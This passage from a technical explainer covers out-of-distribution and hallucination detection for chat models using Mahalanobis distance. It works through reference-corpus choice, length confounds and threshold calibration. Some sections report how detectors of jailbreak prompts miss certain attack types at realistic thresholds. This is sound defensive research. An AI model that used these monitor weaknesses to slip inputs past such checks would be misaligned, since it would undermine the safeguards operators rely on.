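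With a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, PALE reached an AUROC of 0.73 on TruthfulQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.85 on a set of questions from TyDi QA, compared with 0.58, 0.73 and 0.79 for perplexity. PALE did worse than perplexity on CoQA, with 0.58 compared with 0.70.

Xu and colleagues also measure distances to both correct and incorrect answers, but they measure from the model's own output. They use features that describe how much the model's stored knowledge changes a hidden state from layer to layer, rather than raw hidden states. A final model combines the two distances with answer confidence. On Gemma 3 4B Instruct, the method's AUROC was 0.71–0.86, higher than the token-level RMD baseline's on all six datasets. The method used half of each dataset as the reference and another 30% to train the final model, so it needs many more graded answers than a filter alone.

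PALE is easier to set up, but another model, Claude, writes its reference answers. Hidden states can depend on who wrote a text, and a false answer written on request may differ from a mistake the chat model makes on its own. If Claude's false answers are bolder or simpler than the chat model's real errors, a subtle error could lie closer to the truthful set and go undetected.

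## Testing whether a corpus ranks inputs as intended

A corpus can represent normal use well and still make unusual texts look more normal than ordinary ones. This happened with 4chan posts when the reference was web text, with harmful requests when it was safe prompts, and with hallucinated answers in tests by Agnimo and colleagues. The ranking also depends on how much the new texts vary among themselves, so reading through the corpus won't reveal the problem.

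### Displacement and spread

Saghir explains such reversals with an identity for the average squared Mahalanobis distance (MD) of a group of texts. Let the group have mean ν and covariance C, and let the reference corpus have mean μ and covariance Σ, as before. Each text's difference from the reference mean has two parts:

h − μ = (h − ν) + (ν − μ)

Substituting this into the formula for MD gives a squared term for each part and a cross term, 2(ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − ν). Over the whole group, the cross term averages to zero, because the texts' deviations from their own mean cancel out. This leaves

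average MD = (ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ) + tr(Σ⁻¹C)

The first term, the displacement, is the MD of the group's centre. The second, the spread, is a trace (tr), which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Here it is the sum, over all directions, of the group's variance divided by the reference corpus's variance. The identity holds whether or not the texts are Gaussian. If a group varies as much as the reference corpus in every direction, its spread equals the number of dimensions.

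Suppose hidden states have ten dimensions and new normal texts have the same mean and covariance as the reference corpus. Their displacement is 0 and their spread is 10, so their average MD is 10. A group of novel texts has a displacement of 3 but only 40% as much variance in each direction, which gives a spread of 4. Their average MD is 7, so they look more normal than the normal texts even though their centre is farther from the corpus mean.

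If both groups are Gaussian, the AUROC of MD is about 0.29. Position along the line between the two centres would separate the same texts with an AUROC of 0.93. MD also includes nine other directions, and the novel texts are closer to the centre in all of them.

The effect can be much larger in a real model. With 4,096 dimensions, a group with 5% less variance than the reference corpus in every direction has a spread about 205 lower. Its centre would have to be more than 14 standard deviations from the corpus's centre to make up the difference.

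A broad reference corpus increases this risk. New texts from the same mix have a spread close to the number of dimensions, however varied the mix is. But for a narrow kind of novel text, such as one type of harmful request, both terms shrink as the corpus becomes more varied.

### Reversals in small language models

Saghir tested this mainly on Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The study used nine features that summarize how hidden states change from layer to layer, rather than the full hidden states. For example, four describe changes in direction between neighbouring layers, and two describe how the variation among a text's tokens changes with depth.

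For each task, Saghir fitted the mean and covariance to normal texts only, using 200 to 250 for most tasks and 500 for the final Civil Comments test. A text with a larger distance always counted as more unusual. The table gives results on separate test texts, with the normal and novel groups matched for length. The middle columns show the novel group's value minus the normal group's.

| Novel texts (normal texts are the rest) | Displacement | Spread | AUROC of distance |
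|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets (HateSpeech) | +0.38 | −2.08 | 0.444 |
| Toxic chatbot conversations (ToxicChat) | +0.73 | −2.44 | 0.457 |
| Toxic online comments (Civil Comments) | +0.18 | −0.53 | 0.467 |
| Ironic tweets | +0.27 | −1.75 | 0.435 |
| Prompts meant to bypass safety training (Jailbreak) | +4.06 | −1.08 | 0.657 |
| Unwanted text messages (Spam) | +5.09 | +4.34 | 0.742 |

The novel group's centre was farther away in all six tasks. In the four with an AUROC below 0.5, the novel texts were also less spread out, which more than cancelled the effect of the greater distance. The ToxicChat and Jailbreak results are uncertain because length matching left only 62 and 18 texts per group, respectively, and both confidence intervals include 0.5. An earlier round on Civil Comments was also inconclusive, with an AUROC of 0.478.

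The features did contain useful information. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples, using the same nine features, reached 0.644 on HateSpeech, 0.656 on ToxicChat and 0.614 on the ironic tweets, all modestly above 0.5. Reversing the distance score would give only 0.556 on HateSpeech, so a wrong sign explains only part of the gap between the distance score and the classifier.

None of ten further evaluations showed a clear reversal. The AUROC was clearly above 0.5 in five and inconclusive in the other five. Distance worked fairly well for some differences in subject, with an AUROC of 0.69 for sports stories when world news was the reference. The choice of model mattered less than the task. Across five models with 0.36 to 4 billion parameters, 19 of 20 results on the four original tasks fell on the same side of 0.5 as Qwen3-0.6B's, and the other was exactly 0.5.

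To test whether spread affects the ranking, Saghir moved every novel point towards or away from its group's centre until both groups had the same spread, leaving the centres and the normal points unchanged. The AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 on ToxicChat and from 0.444 to 0.545 on HateSpeech. On Spam it fell from 0.742 to 0.636, because the novel texts' larger spread had been raising it. This is good evidence that spread contributed to the reversals. But the adjustment can't be used to correct the ranking in practice, because it requires knowing which texts are novel, and there may be no real text with the altered features.

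Civil Comments also shows that averages can fail to explain a ranking. With equal spread, the toxic comments had the larger average squared distance but an AUROC of only 0.488. AUROC compares individual pairs, so a few very distant texts can raise a group's average without changing most comparisons.

One possible remedy is a typicality test, which also flags texts unusually close to the centre. Saghir tried this by estimating how common each distance was among held-out normal texts. On Civil Comments the AUROC rose from 0.468 to 0.502, which is no better than chance. It fell from 0.748 to 0.666 on Jailbreak and from 0.831 to 0.691 on Spam.

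Nine features are a very compressed description of a model with thousands of coordinates per layer, so the size of these effects may not carry over to full hidden states. A nearest-neighbour distance between averaged final-layer hidden states also reversed on ToxicChat, with an AUROC of 0.302, so the compression alone does not explain that reversal. The same distance reached 0.891 on Spam.

The models are also small by current standards. The main gap regarding corpus choice is that Saghir never scored the same inputs against several kinds of reference corpus. Redrawing the texts 100 times from the same sources left the average AUROC at 0.436 on ToxicChat and 0.409 on HateSpeech, so an unlucky sample did not cause the poor ranking. A different kind of corpus might still have given a better one.

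### When the score measures length

Saghir also found a score that seemed to work well but mostly measured length. The score, adapted from a method for detecting hallucinations, combines how widely a text's token vectors are scattered with how far the representation drifts between layers. On Spam it had an AUROC of 0.919, but the spam messages averaged 2.3 times the length of the normal ones. When Saghir grouped messages by token count and drew equal numbers of spam and normal messages from each group, the AUROC fell to 0.530. On Jailbreak it fell from 0.836 to 0.455.

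Length matching can also raise a result instead of lowering it. On the same Spam data, the distance score's result rose slightly, from 0.828 to 0.848, and a third score's rose from 0.528 to 0.805. Matching also changes which texts are tested. Only 30% of the Spam messages remained, so the matched results cover lengths that both groups share and are weak evidence for how the scores handle very long or very short messages.

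Averaging tends to reduce the spread of longer texts, but their content often also differs, which can increase their displacement. Longer texts may therefore look more normal or more unusual, depending on which effect is larger.

Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, isolated the effect of length by cutting the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths. They measured the average cosine similarity between the comments' vectors, which is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. With the text encoder DeBERTa, the average rose from 0.904 for the first ten words to 0.968 for the first 150. With another encoder, mpnet, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151.

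Subtracting the reference mean, as MD does, doesn't remove the problem by itself. When Liu and Shu subtracted the overall mean from the DeBERTa vectors, similarity was 0.337 at ten words, 0.026 at forty and 0.321 at 150. Very short and very long comments each occupied their own region. Chat models may behave differently from these encoders, so engineers need to measure the effect in the model they use.

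The candidate corpora for a chat model contain texts of very different lengths. WildChat prompts are on average about 15 times as long as Alpaca prompts, and a web page can be far longer. With Alpaca as the reference, a test of long harmful prompts against short harmless ones could give a high AUROC even if harm had no effect on the score, because long prompts are unusual in Alpaca. Replacing Alpaca with WildChat might then lower the AUROC and make the detector seem worse, only because long prompts are common in WildChat.

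Matching token counts may not be enough. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that averaging and changes of subject within a text may cause effects that researchers usually attribute to length. A long email about one problem and an equally long list of unrelated questions could then still have systematically different scores.

For answer scores, length can bias the labels too. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that AUROC is distorted when the score and the measure of correctness both depend on length. Some word-overlap measures give long answers lower marks even when they are correct, so any uncertainty score that rises with length looks better than it is. Under such measures, length alone did about as well as several uncertainty scores, but it came last when another language model judged the answers.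 Santilli and colleagues recommend using a language model as the judge and checking it against human ratings for each new task.

### Rescaling the hidden states

*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) changes the feature vectors rather than the reference corpus to make MD more reliable for image classifiers. Müller and Hein found that in many models the norms (lengths) of these vectors varied far more than they would under a Gaussian. Images with small norms tended to get small distances, so those unlike the reference data passed as normal. Plain black or single-colour images often went undetected for this reason.

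To fix this, they divide every vector by its norm before fitting the Gaussian and before scoring. They tested this on 44 image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of normal pictures. The average share of foreign pictures that also passed fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and all but three models improved.

In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) divide each vector h by ‖h‖^β, where ‖h‖ is its norm and β sets the amount of rescaling. With β = 0 the vectors stay the same, and with β = 1 they all have length 1. The best β varied widely between models and test sets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues choose β from the reference data alone, based on how many directions the data vary in locally and how quickly the variance falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. On average over 12 models, the share of out-of-distribution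 images accepted as in-distribution was 37.2% without rescaling, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β.

There is less evidence for text. Saghir applied unit-length scaling to the nine features on Civil Comments, and the AUROC rose from 0.467 to 0.521. The improvement was statistically clear, but the new value was not clearly above the chance level of 0.5. An engineer could try the same scaling on a chat model's full hidden states. Rescaling takes almost no compute, but the engineer would need to refit the Gaussian and the threshold.

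No adjustment based only on normal data can guarantee a good ranking. Li, Lu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025) used foreign pictures to find the directions in which MD worked best, which raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one set of foreign pictures made detection worse on others. An engineer therefore needs test examples of the inputs the service should flag, even if the detector learns only from normal ones.

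### A test for candidate corpora

Suppose the public library from the earlier example is choosing between Dolly, WildChat and a log of its own visitors' questions. It wants the system to flag requests in Portuguese and requests for medical advice.

Before scoring anything, the engineer writes down which inputs should score high and fixes the rule that a larger distance means more unusual. An AUROC of 0.3 then counts as a failure. Reporting whichever direction works better can never give a result below 0.5, so it shows only that the score can separate the groups. Choosing the direction on separate labelled examples raised Saghir's average over four tasks from 0.575 to 0.625, but it makes the detector depend on examples of what it is supposed to catch.

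Next, the engineer puts all texts into the same chat template and matches the normal and novel inputs for length. It helps to report the AUROC before and after matching, along with the share of texts kept. Ranking the matched inputs by length alone should give an AUROC close to 0.5.

Liu and Shu also suggest replacing every text with a random one of about the same length and repeating the analysis. In their Reddit data, this reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between two political groups, so text length explained most of the difference. For the library, the engineer would replace both the medical requests and the ordinary questions with random prompts of matching length. If the AUROC stayed high, the score would be responding to length.

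The test also needs harmless inputs from sources outside the candidate corpora, because otherwise a score can pass just by separating one dataset from another. Enquiries to another library would be a good choice. The medical requests should score higher than both these enquiries and the original library's questions.

Thresholds should be set on real traffic held out from the fit. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested a perplexity score and four detectors that use a model's internal signals to find prompts meant to bypass safety training. Thresholds set to flag 5% of Dolly prompts flagged more than 5% of harmless WildChat prompts in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

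MTK compares a new prompt with its nearest harmless and harmful reference prompts at each layer. Some of its harmless reference prompts came from Dolly, and other Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, which made the threshold too low. An equally small sample of ToxicChat gave a better threshold, so the small number of Dolly prompts was not the reason.

For Llama 2, correcting the threshold using real users' prompts lowered the average share of attacks that MTK caught from 97% to 57%. It caught only 11% of one type of attack, although the AUROC for that type was 0.94. The library should therefore measure how many Portuguese and medical requests each corpus catches at the actual threshold, and report the two kinds separately.

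If the library has only a few hundred questions, it can use all of them for both fitting and scoring by leaving each question out of the Gaussian fit when scoring it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with 200 examples, scoring each one against a Gaussian fitted to the other 199.

Finally, the engineer refits the score on other samples and other corpora. Samples from the same source show how much the results vary by chance. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, resample the reference data 200 times and record the standard deviation T of each input's score. If the original score is s and the threshold is t, the chance that another sample would reverse the verdict is roughly

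Φ(−|s − t| / T)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a threshold of 5,000 and a T of 100, an input scoring 5,100 has about a 16% chance of a different verdict, while one scoring 5,300 has about a 0.1% chance.

Lee and Kang tested this on images, using a simpler distance that needs no inverse covariance matrix. They resample with replacement, which on a text corpus would leave about 37% of the distinct texts out of each sample and make a large covariance matrix even harder to estimate. For MD, it is safer to draw several separate samples of equal size from a larger collection. A result can also be stable across samples and still be wrong, as Saghir's repeated reversals show.

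The choice of reference sample can greatly affect results for particular kinds of input. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference prompts but kept the test prompts fixed, the share of one attack type that MTK caught on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. They also replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with prompts resembling that attack. On Llama 3, this raised the share caught from 0.2% to 100%, but the average for the other eleven types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. Replacing the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts had almost no effect. MTK is not a density score, but the experiment shows that improving a reference set for one kind of input can make it worse for others.

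To compare Dolly, WildChat and the visitors' questions, the engineer keeps the model, layer, pooling and formula the same. The formula should be chosen as carefully as the corpus. When Chen and colleagues replaced the distance in their harmful-text detector with a Mahalanobis version, the AUROC hardly changed on three models but fell from 0.818 to 0.577 on GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Each corpus should also supply the same number of reference texts, because small corpora inflate the scores of new texts.

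The engineer then scores the same inputs against each corpus and looks at the ones whose rank changes most. Calculating displacement and spread for each kind of input helps explain the changes. If medical requests are far from the centre of WildChat but vary much less than its prompts, the visitors' questions may be a better corpus because they cover a narrower range. If medical requests rank below ordinary questions under all three corpora, a classifier trained on labelled requests is probably a better choice.

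Trying several corpora and keeping the best one makes that corpus look better than it is, especially when the test set is small. The library should use one half of the test inputs to choose the corpus and the other half to measure its performance.
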